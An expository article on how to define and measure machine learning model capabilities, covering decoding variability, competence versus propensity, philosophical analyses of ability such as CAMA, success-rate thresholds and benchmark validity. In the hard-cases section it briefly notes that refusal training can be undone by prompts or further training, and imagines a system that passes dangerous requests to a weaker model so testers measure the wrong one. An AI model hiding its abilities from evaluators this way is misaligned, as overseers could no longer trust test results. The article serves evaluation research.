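# How to define and measure whether a machine learning model has a given capability

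## What a capability claim says and what a test consists of

A capability of a machine learning model is something the model can do, as distinct from something it did on one occasion. Examples include adding two numbers and writing code that exploits a flaw in other software. Researchers also use the word "ability" for the same thing. A capability evaluation is a test of whether a model has a given capability.

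Such tests are necessary because engineers do not write the rules a machine learning model follows. They train it on data, adjusting millions or billions of internal numbers (the parameters) until its outputs improve, and this training does not produce a list of what the model can do. People at least know what to test when a program is trained for one purpose, such as playing the board game Go. But a large language model, which produces text piece by piece, has no single purpose, and people use it for tasks its developers never had in mind.

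### From a claim to something checkable

Capability claims have the form *model M is able to do X*, as in "GPT-4 is able to pass the bar exam" or "this model can add two-digit numbers". Nobody could check such a claim as it stands, even though it has the form of an ordinary factual claim.

Philosophers who write about machine learning use the example of Kevin, who supposedly can tell Ming vases from forgeries. A natural test is to show him genuine and forged vases one at a time and compare his verdicts with what experts already know. Each vase is a *query*, one instance of the task. The *success condition* is that his verdict matches the vase's known origin. But a tester could also ask Kevin to list the features that give a forgery away, and he might do well with the vases and badly with the list. Or the tester might have only Yuan vases, in which case his results are evidence about the claim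 only to the extent that Yuan forgeries resemble Ming ones. The claim about Kevin can't be judged until somebody chooses the queries and the success condition that will stand for the ability, a choice called the *operationalisation* of the ability.

Even this is incomplete without the *background conditions*, which are everything the tester holds fixed around Kevin while he works. They include the light in the room, how long he may look, and whether he may pick the vase up and feel the glaze. Changing them can change Kevin's results even if he hasn't changed.

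A test of whether a model can add two-digit numbers has the same parts. A query is a pair of numbers, such as 23 and 34. The success condition is that the output equals their sum, 57. To give the query to a language model, the tester has to word it as an input, or prompt, such as "What is 23 + 34?" or "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model may get one of these right and the other wrong, even though both express the same query. The wording is therefore one of the background conditions, along with the settings that control how the model picks its words, any tools it can use, such as a calculator, and any filters on its inputs or outputs.

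A capability claim also needs to specify what M refers to. Products built on language models usually surround the model with a scaffold, software that gives it tools, memory or repeated calls. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out that a capacity missing from the bare model may appear once a scaffold is added. Their example is the cooperative card game Hanabi, where added steps for reasoning and verification turned failed coordination into reasonable play. This could mean that the model gained an ability, or that the larger system has one the model lacks. A workable convention is to take M to be the trained model alone, meaning its architecture and parameters, and to count everything else as background conditions. This fits how testers talk, since they vary the prompts and tools but still refer to the same model. It fits less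 well when performance depends heavily on the scaffold, and then it is more natural to treat the whole as a new system.

A *benchmark* records such choices so that they can be reused. It consists of a fixed set of queries (or a fixed procedure for generating them) with success conditions, and a rule for turning the passes and fails into a score, most often the share of queries passed. A benchmark for addition might contain a thousand pairs of numbers and their sums. Because a benchmark fixes one operationalisation of a capability, two laboratories can compare results without first arguing about what counts as adding, but the user of a model may care about a different operationalisation. No benchmark exists for most things that people want from a model, such as organising one particular person's calendar.

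### How a language model turns a query into an answer

Kevin might give different verdicts on the same vase on different days. Language models vary in a similar way, through a well-understood mechanism.

Software called a tokenizer first cuts the prompt into *tokens*, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, typically between 50,000 and 200,000 according to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers without technical training. The model uses the tokens in the text so far to score every token in its vocabulary as a possible next token, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one. In Barolo's example, a model given the words "The study found that" might assign 8% to "participants", 6% to "women" and 5% to "men", with thousands of other tokens sharing the rest. A decoding procedure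 then picks one token and appends it to the text. The cycle repeats with the longer text until the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches a maximum length.

The simplest decoding procedure always takes the most probable token. This is *greedy decoding*. The alternative is *sampling*: the procedure draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so that a token with probability 0.2 comes up about one time in five. A setting called *temperature*, written T, controls how much the draw favours the front-runners. If z_i is the score of token i, its probability is

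p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work this through for an imaginary customer-support system with only four possible next tokens, whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0.

| Temperature | Look up the order | Escalate the case | Ask for clarification | Deny the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
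| 1 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 |
| 2 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 |

The decoding procedure can change whether a system passes a test, even when the model and the scores it produces stay the same. If the right step is to look up the order, the system passes every time under greedy decoding, about 64 times in 100 when sampling at temperature 1, and about 45 times in 100 at temperature 2. If the right step is to escalate, greedy decoding fails every time, while sampling at temperature 1 succeeds in about one run out of five. A tester who reports that the model "got it right" or "got it wrong" is therefore describing the model and the decoding procedure together, and under sampling the result also depends on chance.

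Real answers are many tokens long, which makes the variation larger. The model computes the scores for each new token from the text so far, including the tokens it has already drawn, so one different draw near the beginning can lead to a different line of reasoning. Hydari and Iqbal stress that in a system that acts, an early difference can lead to a different database query or program edit.

Setting the temperature to zero often fails to remove this variation in practice. The formula would require dividing by zero, so most software uses greedy decoding instead. Barolo writes that greedy decoding gives identical outputs for identical inputs, which is true in theory. But *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) describes how the same prompt can produce different tokens at temperature zero, depending on whether the computer processes it alone or in a batch with other requests. The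 cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c), and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two candidate tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digit can decide which one is chosen, after which the two answers diverge.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compares token probabilities across several types of processor, batch sizes and models. The numerical variation was negligible for tokens with a probability close to 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8. A model should therefore give the same answer every time to an arithmetic problem on which one answer has nearly all the probability. Its answer can change between runs when a right answer and a wrong one are almost equally likely, and whether people say the model has the capability often depends on these queries.

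### Competence, propensity and setting

Variation of this kind is one reason to separate an ability from the behaviour that shows it. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for speakers of a language in 1965, calling the two *competence* and *performance*. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) restates it without presupposing anything about human-like knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour meets some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Either can occur without the other. For example, a student may do well by cheating, or know the material but fail out of nerves. Millière and Rathkopf complain that people who study language models almost always consider the possibility of performance without competence and seldom the reverse.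 The complaint is fair, but their definition leaves open the hard question of which conditions count as ideal. A student who fails at mental arithmetic may succeed at once with pen and paper, and people can disagree about whether the paper belongs in a test of arithmetic or spoils it.

A model may also fail at something, or never do it, because it tends to do something else. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally defines a capability as what a system can do and a *propensity* as what it tends to do. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) give the example of a system that is good at assigning staff to tasks but has a bias about gender or age. The bias makes its assignments unfair or inefficient, although they are optimal whenever those factors are absent. More training in scheduling would not obviously help, because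 the bias causes the failure.

Capabilities and propensities also differ formally. In the usual statistical models, more of a capability never lowers the chance of success, whereas a propensity, such as risk aversion, can be too strong or too weak for the task. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built a model in which propensities have an ideal range and applied it to six families of language models. They predicted success better from capabilities and propensities together than from either alone, which is some evidence that the distinction is useful.

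The last distinction is between having an ability in a particular setting and having it in general. Suppose, unrealistically, that a company places a filter between its model and the public that catches every phishing email the model writes. Users of the product cannot get a phishing email out of it, so the model lacks the ability *in that setting*. It keeps the general ability, which will reappear if someone runs the model without the filter. A person or model can also have an ability in one setting but lack it in general. Kevin could judge every vase correctly for an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has already seen with their labels, yet be unable to judge a new one. Whether "Kevin can spot forgeries" is true then depends on whether the speaker means at the auctioneer's or anywhere. One correct verdict on one vase settles neither version of the claim. Philosophers disagree about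 how best to define the general ability.

### What a person can do with the model

Even if model M is able to do X, a person may not be able to do X using M. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested both abilities on the same material. Doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a patient has to decide what might be wrong and where to seek help, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. When the researchers gave the full scenarios to three language models, the models named a relevant medical condition in 94.9% of cases on average. The researchers then recruited 1,298 people in Britain and randomly assigned them to work through scenarios either with one of these models or with whatever method they would normally use at home. People with a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly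 less often than the control group.

In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the person's first message left out part of the necessary information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about two thirds of all the conversations or somewhat more, but people often did not include it in their final answer. The three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old, so the percentages should not be taken to describe current ones. But the reason for the gap between the two tests does not depend on the models' age. In the first test, the models received a complete description written by doctors, while in the second they received whatever a layperson thought to type. The background conditions therefore differed between the tests, and patients face those of the second.

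The inference can also fail in the other direction. A model that cannot produce working malware by itself might still give an inexperienced programmer enough pieces to finish it.

Which of these claims matters depends on who wants to know. A developer comparing a new version of a model with the previous one can often rely on a benchmark run under fixed conditions. A regulator concerned about malware has reason to look at the model's general ability and at what people can do with its help, and may take even rare successes seriously, because a determined person can keep trying. A correct sum that a model merely remembered is of little use to a scientist who wants to explain how the model adds, though someone who only wants the sums done may not care. The setting matters too. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that an evaluation of how well a system classifies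 things carries a different significance in healthcare or criminal justice than in recommending entertainment.

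## Definitions of having a capability

Nobody defends the crudest definition, on which a model can add if it answers one addition problem correctly and can't if it gets one wrong. In 2024, the philosophers who introduced the example of Kevin, the judge of Ming vases, used this definition's faults to draw up three requirements for a better one.

The more reliably a model succeeds at a task, the stronger the evidence that it has the capability, other things being equal. A program that ignores its input and draws every token uniformly at random could produce any text that a language model could, so if the possibility of success were enough, the program would count as able to prove theorems and diagnose illnesses. The reliability required depends on the capability, since even rare successes may matter when the capability is harmful.

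A definition should also distinguish *competence* from *performance*, so that a model's ability doesn't count as having changed when a tester merely finds a better way to elicit it. For example, researchers have raised language models' scores on a set of abstract puzzles just by changing how the tokenizer splits the text. It would be odd to conclude that the models had become better at abstract reasoning.

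The remaining requirement, *non-coincidence*, excludes success by accident. Kevin might remember the labels, as at the auctioneer's, or he might sort the vases by wear in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, if a prompt tells a language model to output 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34, the model will give the correct sum without adding the numbers. Success through a shortcut is coincidental only if the shortcut and the ability would give different answers in some possible case. If Kevin had a rule of thumb that gave the right verdict on all vases, it would be fair to say that he could detect forgeries by using it.

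### Success under some conditions

A natural definition that meets the first two requirements is the *existential* one:

*M is able to X if and only if there are some background conditions in which M reliably succeeds at X across queries.*

The philosophers who proposed the three requirements call this the orthodox view, and they think most machine learning researchers hold it without stating it. It comes from a standard account of the word "can", under which "Susie can hit the bullseye" means that her hitting it is compatible with certain facts about her and her circumstances. Mandelkern, Schultheis and Boylan (2016) object in *Agentive Modals* that this is too weak. Their Susie is a small child who hardly ever hits the dartboard. Her next throw could hit the bullseye, but that doesn't make her able to hit it. Restricting the account to what would be normal for Susie doesn't help, because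 she is able to say "The world is everything that is the case", which would be at least as abnormal for a small child as hitting the bullseye.

The word "reliably" in the definition for models addresses the cases of Susie and the random program. The words "some background conditions" account for the difference between competence and performance, since a model that fails with one prompt might still succeed with another.

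But the definition does badly on non-coincidence because it doesn't limit how a tester may turn a query into a prompt. She could add the two numbers herself and ask the model to repeat the result, and the model would reliably output the right sum for every pair of numbers. By this definition, any model that can copy can also add, and can do any other task whose answers the tester can supply.

### Success if one tried

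Philosophers of human action have long had another idea, which is that abilities connect what people try to do with what they achieve. The *simple conditional analysis* is:

*S is able to X if and only if S would X if S tried to X.*

Under one definition, being able to do something means that you would do it if you tried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) finds a similar definition in David Hume. The definition handles Susie's case well, because she would say the strange sentence if she tried, but nobody can be confident that she would hit the bullseye if she tried.

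The best-known counterexample comes from Keith Lehrer. A man is offered a bowl of red sweets, which he has a pathological aversion to touching. If he tried to take one, he would succeed, because he could only try if the aversion weren't holding him back. But he can't try, so he can't take one. Roderick Chisholm made the same kind of objection. In another version, a person in a coma would walk if he tried to, because he would have to be awake to try, but he can't walk now.

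The analysis also fails in the opposite direction, because someone can be able to do something and yet fail when they try. If a skilled golfer tries an easy shot and misses, most people would still say that he was able to make it. A healthy person can breathe normally for the next five minutes, but might not if they tried to, because concentrating on breathing disturbs it.

Mandelkern and colleagues repair the analysis by letting the person try something else:

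*S is able to X if and only if there is some action A, practically available to S, such that S would X if S tried to A.*

An action is normally "practically available" to a person if they could reasonably decide on it with a view to doing X or to not doing X. For example, a person who wants to breathe normally can get on with some work, and a golfer whose shot was spoiled by a gust of wind could have allowed for the wind by aiming to the right of a certain tree. Taking a red sweet is not practically available to a man whose phobia is so strong that nobody can even entertain the idea of his trying.

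This repair works only for a man who knows about his phobia, and critics have pointed out that people can have phobias without realising it. Such a man could deliberate sensibly, decide to take a sweet, and then find that he was unable to reach for it. To exclude him, the repair would have to count an action as available only if the person is able to try it, which presupposes the notion of ability it was meant to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar complaint. Mandelkern and colleagues reply that they want to elucidate talk of ability, not reduce it to something else. That is a fair aim for a theory of what "can" means, but less satisfactory for someone who wants to know what an ability is. Kearl and Wallace (2024), in *Agentive modals and agentive modality*, argue that conditional theories have always taken the ability to perform basic actions for granted, and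 conclude that probably no such theory will succeed.

These definitions are also hard to apply to machine learning models, because it is doubtful whether models try to do things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy restricts the word "ability" to agents, so a glass's fragility is a disposition rather than an ability. People ordinarily use the word more broadly. They say that a lift is able to carry three thousand pounds, and they don't mean that it would do so if it tried.

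### The conditional analysis of model abilities

The philosophers who set the three requirements proposed a definition that combines the existential and conditional ideas. They call it the *conditional analysis of model abilities*, or CAMA:

*M is able to X if and only if there are some background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if M's output is best explained by its being directed at X, then M succeeds at X.*

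The clause about explanation plays the role that trying plays in the human case. For brevity, its proponents say that the model "tries", but they don't mean that it has intention, will or awareness. Explaining an output by what it is directed at means identifying the task that best predicts what the model would have produced if the input had been different. If a model outputs 57 because it is adding 23 and 34, it should output 58 when 24 replaces 23, and still output 57 when "plus" replaces the plus sign. If it is following an instruction to say 57 whatever the question, changing 23 to 24 should make no difference. Testers can check these predictions by changing the input.

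A model can therefore attempt a task and fail. If it outputs 67 for 23 + 34, the best explanation may be that it tried to add and made a carrying error, in which case the output counts against its ability to add. If it outputs "I'd rather not do sums", it hasn't attempted the task, so the output doesn't count either way.

To apply the definition, a tester generates many queries and runs them under several sets of background conditions. She discards the outputs that are not attempts, using a test fixed in advance. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries in at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If the tester does the sums herself and asks the model to repeat the results, the outputs don't show that it can add, because copying explains them better than adding does.

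Distinguishing between trying and succeeding also separates two effects of prompting that a raw score combines. Putting a few solved examples before a query helps at least partly by getting the model to attempt the intended task instead of another one. Asking it to reason step by step mostly makes it more likely to succeed once it attempts the task.

### Definitions by success rate

Researchers who build and train models usually prefer definitions they can compute. These resemble a recent definition by the philosopher Romy Jaster, under which a person has the ability to do something if she does it in a high enough proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to. The machine learning definitions also use the proportion of successes, but they leave out the requirement of intention.

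Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) average over queries and prompts. Let Q be a distribution of queries, P a distribution of prompts, and m(M; q, p) the model's score on query q with prompt p. The capability is present if

E[m(M; q, p)] ≥ τ, with q drawn from Q and p from P,

where E stands for the average and τ is a baseline. They add that the average must be significantly above the baseline and must survive small changes of meaning in the queries and prompts. The baseline is useful because it can be set at what guessing would achieve. An average does hide differences, however. A model that always solves half the queries and never the other half gets the same score as one that solves every query half the time.

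*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by defining capability separately for each query. A model is capable of solving a query if its probability of success is at least 0.125, incapable if the probability is below about 0.023, and in transition if it is in between. The upper threshold is one in eight, so a capable model gets at least one correct answer in eight attempts on average. The lower threshold is 3/128, roughly the highest success probability that is still plausible after 128 failures in a row.

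Under these bounds, a model can be capable of every step in a task but incapable of the whole task. For example, if a task has five independent steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.3, it completes all five with probability 0.3⁵, or about 0.0024. If training raises the probability for each step to 0.7, the probability for the whole task rises to about 0.168, and the model becomes capable of it. Wang and colleagues tested this mechanism by training models only on single operations in made-up algebraic systems and then giving them problems with two to five operations. The product of the success rates on the steps predicted success on the whole problem well, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96.

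They take this as evidence in a dispute over whether reinforcement learning gives models new capabilities or only brings out existing ones. In the kind of reinforcement learning at issue, a model is rewarded for answers that a program can check. The experiment does support the claim that small improvements multiply, but whether the result is a *new* capability depends partly on the definition. Someone who holds the existential view could argue that the model might have solved the same problems before this training if software had fed it one step at a time and checked each answer, so the training made an existing ability easier to use.

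Under these bounds, a model can also count as capable by guessing or by having memorised the answer. A model that guesses on a question with four options is right with probability 0.25, twice the probability required. Guessing doesn't affect the experiment, because the algebra problems were much harder to guess.

*Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (Li, Yuan and Xu, 2026) treats a capability as a stable pattern of behaviour across a group of queries, rather than across a whole benchmark or on a single query. The queries in a group share four features: the information supplied, the type of task, the operations needed to solve it, and the form the answer must take. The paper shows why the form of the answer matters with a case in which further training cut a model's score on BBH, a collection of hard reasoning tasks, by almost half, to 25.14. The model was often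 giving the right answer but then kept writing, so the scoring software did not credit it, and the model appeared to have become worse at reasoning. The training had omitted the signal that teaches a model when to stop. With the signal restored, the score was 66.44, higher than before the further training.

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) gives the most modest definition, that a capability is what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. This usefully requires testers to state the protocol, but it leaves "can" unexplained. If "can" means only what the system *does* under the protocol, then every change of prompt changes the capability, and competence is no longer different from performance.

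### Three hard cases

Under all of the definitions, a model that adds correctly whenever asked is capable of addition. The table shows how each definition applies to three harder cases: a model whose training makes it refuse a request however it is worded, the model that writes phishing emails behind a perfect filter, and a model that succeeds with a single odd prompt and fails with all others.

| Definition | Always refuses | Perfect filter | One odd prompt |
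|---|---|---|---|
| Existential | Not able | Able | Able |
| Simple conditional | Able | Not able while the filter is on | Unclear |
| CAMA | Unclear; not able once repaired | Able | Able, if the output is a real attempt |
| Success rate | Not able | Not able if scored after the filter | Not able, unless the test uses that prompt |

Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests by rewarding the responses that people prefer. This training probably leaves most abilities in place, because it changes the model little compared with earlier training, a small amount of further training undoes it, and cleverly worded prompts get round it. Under CAMA, the model still has these abilities because it would succeed if it tried, although the training makes it try less often. Success-rate definitions wrongly imply that the model lacks the ability if the tester uses only ordinary requests,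 because a refusal scores the same as a failed attempt.

Suppose the training worked perfectly, so that no prompt produced an attempt. Many people would say that the model had lost the ability. The simple conditional analysis implies that the model still has it, for the same reason that it implies Lehrer's man is able to take a red sweet. CAMA also has trouble with this case. If its conditional is about the outputs the model actually produces, it is trivially true because there are no attempts, and a model that had never attempted chess would count as able to play it. If the conditional is about what would happen if the model did try, CAMA's proponents admit that it isn't clear there is a fact about that.

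They suggest adopting Mandelkern and colleagues' repair with one change. For a model that produces text, an action is available to the extent that the model is likely to produce text that amounts to performing it. The perfect refuser has no such action available in any conditions, so it lacks the ability. Kearl and Wallace's objection also applies less to this version than to the original, because the probability of producing some text is not itself an ability. However, under ordinary sampling every token has a probability above zero, so every text is available to some tiny degree. CAMA therefore needs a numerical threshold for availability, much like the ones in Wang and colleagues' definition.

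A related puzzle is whether a model has a capability that prompts fail to bring out but changes inside the model do. Balasubramanian and colleagues distinguish *latent* capabilities, which prompting or steering can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. Steering means adding a pattern of numbers to the model's internal activity while it works. They took such a pattern from a larger model, by comparing a version that reasoned step by step with one that didn't, and added it to a smaller model. The smaller model's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 8.0% to 20.1%, with its parameters unchanged. Under the existential view, it had the extra ability all along if steering counts as a background condition. But there has to be some limit on what counts, because enough interference could force a model to output anything, which is another form of the copying problem.

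**The filter.** A glass packed in styrofoam is still fragile, although it wouldn't break if someone struck it. Philosophers who study dispositions say that the packing *masks* the fragility. In the same way, a perfect filter masks the model's ability to write phishing emails, if success means getting an email to the user. The simple conditional analysis doesn't distinguish a masked ability from a missing one. The existential view and CAMA both do, because they let the tester consider conditions without the filter. CAMA's success here therefore comes entirely from the part it shares with the older existential view.

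Some philosophers resist this conclusion for human beings. They argue that if an obstacle would stop someone from acting, and that person can't control whether it is there, then in one ordinary sense the person is unable to act. The usual reply is that the person lacks the ability in that setting but keeps the general ability. For a model, which of the two matters depends on who controls the filter. The general ability may not matter to a customer who can't switch the filter off, but it matters to the company and to anyone who might steal the parameters.

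Philosophers also discuss a glass that would turn to steel just before anything struck it. A comparable machine learning system would recognise dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. A tester who didn't know about the switch would measure the weaker model instead of the one she meant to test, and no definition of ability can prevent that mistake.

Under the existential view, a model has a capability if even one prompt, however odd, works reliably across queries. A comparison with people gives this view some support. Suppose two people can memorise a shuffled pack of cards, one only while listening to heavy metal and the other only while listening to classical music. Both have the ability, even though no single set of "normal" conditions would reveal it in both. Models may likewise differ in the prompts that suit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a spectrum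 from *global* abilities, which people can exercise in a wide range of circumstances, to *local* ones, which they can exercise in only a few. A model that succeeds only with one odd prompt has an extremely local ability. An average over prompts measures something closer to how global an ability is, which is often what a user wants to know, rather than whether the ability exists.

Whether a model has a capability can also depend on whether anybody knows the prompt that elicits it. Mandelkern and colleagues imagine a person, Lizzie, in a falling plane, facing a hundred buttons. One turns on the autopilot and the rest ignite the fuel. If Lizzie doesn't know which is which, the crew will have reason to be angry with her for saying "I can turn on the autopilot". But an observer who knows that the seventh button is the right one can truly say that she can, because she only has to press it. Both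 standards are correct, the first based on what Lizzie knows and the second on the facts. A developer deciding whether a model is fit for customers has reason to use the first standard. A security team should use the second, since an attacker, unlike Lizzie, can usually keep trying prompts until one works.

Under CAMA, whether the model has the ability depends on why the prompt works. The model lacks the ability if it is copying answers contained in the prompt, but has it if the prompt somehow gets it to add. The test that goes with this definition doesn't quite match it. Under the test, an output is not an attempt at addition if it changes when the tester rewords the question without changing its meaning, but with the odd prompt, any rewording makes the model fail. To get the intended result, the tester has to hold the odd part of the prompt fixed as a background condition and reword only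 the rest, and CAMA offers no general rule for deciding which part to hold fixed.

### What an output is directed at

The most serious objection to CAMA is that behaviour doesn't settle which task an output is directed at, because any finite set of answers fits more than one task. A model that has added a thousand pairs of numbers correctly might be adding, or it might be doing something that agrees with addition on those pairs and differs elsewhere. CAMA's proponents accept this. Testers can look for inputs on which two explanations make different predictions. If there are none, as perhaps with "genuine" understanding of language and a perfect imitation of it, no behavioural test will help, and researchers may have to study the computation inside the model. For some abilities, such as translation, it is also hard to change the input at all without changing the task.

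This is tolerable for most practical purposes. Scientists always choose between explanations that fit the data, and a regulator who wants to know whether a model can write malware doesn't need to distinguish malware-writing from a perfect imitation of it. But inferring goals from behaviour raises further problems. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) discusses definitions under which any agent counts as directed at whatever it cannot influence, so that a stone could count as wanting cheese. Excluding goals that the agent cannot affect rules out the stone, but in other cases the verdict still depends on how the observer divides up the world. The paper also describes a method for measuring how willing an agent is to pursue a task, which assumes that the agent has the relevant capability. CAMA instead starts from directedness and infers capability. When a model fails and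 the tester has established neither its capability nor what it was doing, each method depends on the result of the other.

This matters because CAMA lets the tester discard outputs. Suppose a model gets 30 out of 100 additions right, however the tester words them, and on the other 70 gives wrong numbers that change with the wording. Under the behavioural test, those 70 outputs aren't attempts at addition, so the tester discards them and the model has succeeded on 30 attempts out of 30. The natural description, though, is that the model can do some sums and guesses at the rest. CAMA's proponents advise caution when a model tries on only a narrow range of queries, and fixing the test in advance stops testers from excusing failures after seeing them. Neither precaution removes the bias in the model's favour, because a model that is bad at a task will often give unstable answers, which the tester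 then discards.

CAMA is therefore more convincing as a reason to reject successes than as a reason to excuse failures. When a model succeeds, the tester can look for a rival explanation, such as copying, and run a test where that explanation predicts a different output. Before excluding a failure, she should have positive evidence that the model was doing something else, such as an explicit refusal. She should also report how many outputs she discarded, since 30 successes out of 30 attempts mean something different if there were 100 queries than if there were 31.

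## Choosing tasks and success conditions that stand for the capability

Every definition of a capability leaves the choice of queries and success conditions to the tester. This choice is easy for two-digit addition, because a tester could use all 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers and nobody disputes the answers. But two testers checking whether a model "can reason" may test quite different things.

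### From "can reason" to a set of queries

The tester first has to narrow the claim. Psychologists, for example, usually treat reasoning as a broad capability that shows in many narrower tasks. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, mentions sequence continuation, syllogisms (short arguments from two premises to a conclusion) and planning. The table gives a possible version of each.

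| Task | Example query | Success condition | Claim that good results support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence continuation | 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, ? | The output is 21 | The model can find simple rules behind sequences |
| Syllogisms | All birds can swim. Sparrows are birds. Does it follow that sparrows can swim? | The output is "yes" | The model can tell whether a conclusion follows |
| Planning | Put a pile of blocks into a given order, moving one at a time | Every move is legal and the final order is right | The model can find a series of steps that works |

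A model could do well on any one of these tasks and badly on the others, so success on a single task doesn't show that it can reason. Psychologists call something like reasoning, which nobody can observe directly, a *construct*. When a test leaves out part of its construct, they call the problem *construct underrepresentation*.

After choosing a task, the tester describes the range of queries it covers. For sequences, she has to decide whether to include only numbers or also items such as "Monday, Wednesday, Friday", and how complicated the rules may be. She also has to decide how to handle sequences with more than one sensible continuation, such as 2, 4, 8, which could continue with 16 if each number is double the last, or with 14 if the gaps grow by two. For syllogisms, she needs to include valid arguments with false conclusions and invalid arguments with true ones. Otherwise, a model could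 pass by ignoring the premises and judging only whether each conclusion is true.

The range is usually far too large to test in full, so the tester takes a sample. If she draws queries at random, the model's score on them is an unbiased estimate of its score on the whole range. She can also target the sample, for instance by choosing equal numbers of easy and hard sequences, which guarantees that rare kinds appear. The easiest method is *convenience sampling*, which means using whatever questions already exist. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that doesn't allow calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a model's score on them doesn't predict how it will do with larger numbers.

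The success condition can change the claim even if the queries stay the same. In the planning test, the tester might accept any plan that works or only the shortest one. A model that always finds a working plan but rarely the shortest would pass under the first condition and fail under the second.

Finally, she has to check the *grader*, the person or software that applies the success condition. Many automatic graders require the output to match a stored answer exactly, so they may fail a model that writes "The next number is 21" instead of "21". Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) met this problem in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, when they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They compared their rankings of the models with those from an earlier project, HELM, using a correlation that is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.74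 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where models wrote free answers and the grader required an exact match. This is probably because HELM's prompts contained solved examples, which show a model what format to use, and the new prompts did not. The figures are rough because only three models appeared in both projects, but the gap is a good reason to read some outputs before trusting a ranking.

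A tester can check a grader by marking a sample of outputs by hand. She should count the right answers it rejects separately from the wrong answers it accepts, since the first error lowers the score and the second raises it. The same check applies when the grader is a language model.

### Whether the test measures the capability

*Construct validity* is the degree to which a test measures the capability its designers say it measures. Researchers look for several kinds of evidence for it. A test has *face validity* if it looks suitable. This is weak evidence on its own, because a set of syllogisms can look suitable even if a model can pass by ignoring the premises. A test has *convergent validity* if its results agree with those of other tests for the same capability, and *divergent* (or discriminant) validity if they differ from the results of tests for other capabilities. It has *ecological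 validity* if its queries and conditions resemble those the model will meet in use. For example, a puzzle about moving blocks may be a reasonable planning test for warehouse software but a poor one for software that schedules hospital shifts.

Desai and colleagues tested benchmarks for convergent and divergent validity by grouping them according to what their designers wanted to measure. Two reasoning benchmarks ranked the models about as similarly as a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark did. The researchers also compared benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusing harmful requests, and found that a shared scoring format predicted agreement between two benchmarks about twice as strongly as a shared subject did.

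A benchmark can look suitable and still fail this kind of check. BBQ tests for social bias with questions such as who is strong, given only that Maria and John often go to the gym together. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Model rankings by accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks.

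These results don't prove that reasoning and knowledge are the same thing in language models. If a school tested pupils aged five to fifteen, those with longer arms would also have larger vocabularies, because both increase with age. Models differ in size and training much as pupils differ in age, and Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not control for general ability. Their method can still detect a large difference. They found that models better at refusing harmful requests tended to be worse at accepting harmless ones, as the designers of the tests for excessive refusal had expected.

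### What makes a test valid

Psychologists disagree about what all this evidence is evidence *of*. Freiesleben compares three accounts.

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed in 1955 that a construct gets its meaning from a *nomological network*, the web of its expected relations to other constructs and to observable results. A tester who follows this account writes down the network before building any test. Freiesleben suggests starting from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human cognitive abilities, which has narrow tasks at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning above them, and a general factor at the top. The tester builds a benchmark for each task and uses a weighted average of the results as the reasoning score. She then checks across many models whether the score shows the relations expected from the network, rising with working memory and being unrelated to emotional intelligence.

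Samuel Messick, and later Michael Kane, held that validity is a property of the inferences people draw from a score. On this *inferential* account, the tester has to justify each step from the score to its interpretation and use. Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 for a *causal* account, in which a test is valid only if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores.

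Freiesleben prefers networks to the causal and inferential accounts for language models. Researchers have found mechanisms inside models for narrow operations such as addition, but nothing comparable for reasoning. The causal account is too strict because it would rule out talk of capabilities until such mechanisms are found, and that talk helps people describe and predict what models do. The inferential account avoids this problem, but it doesn't define reasoning. Kane himself accepted that inferences about abstract constructs usually need the support of a network.

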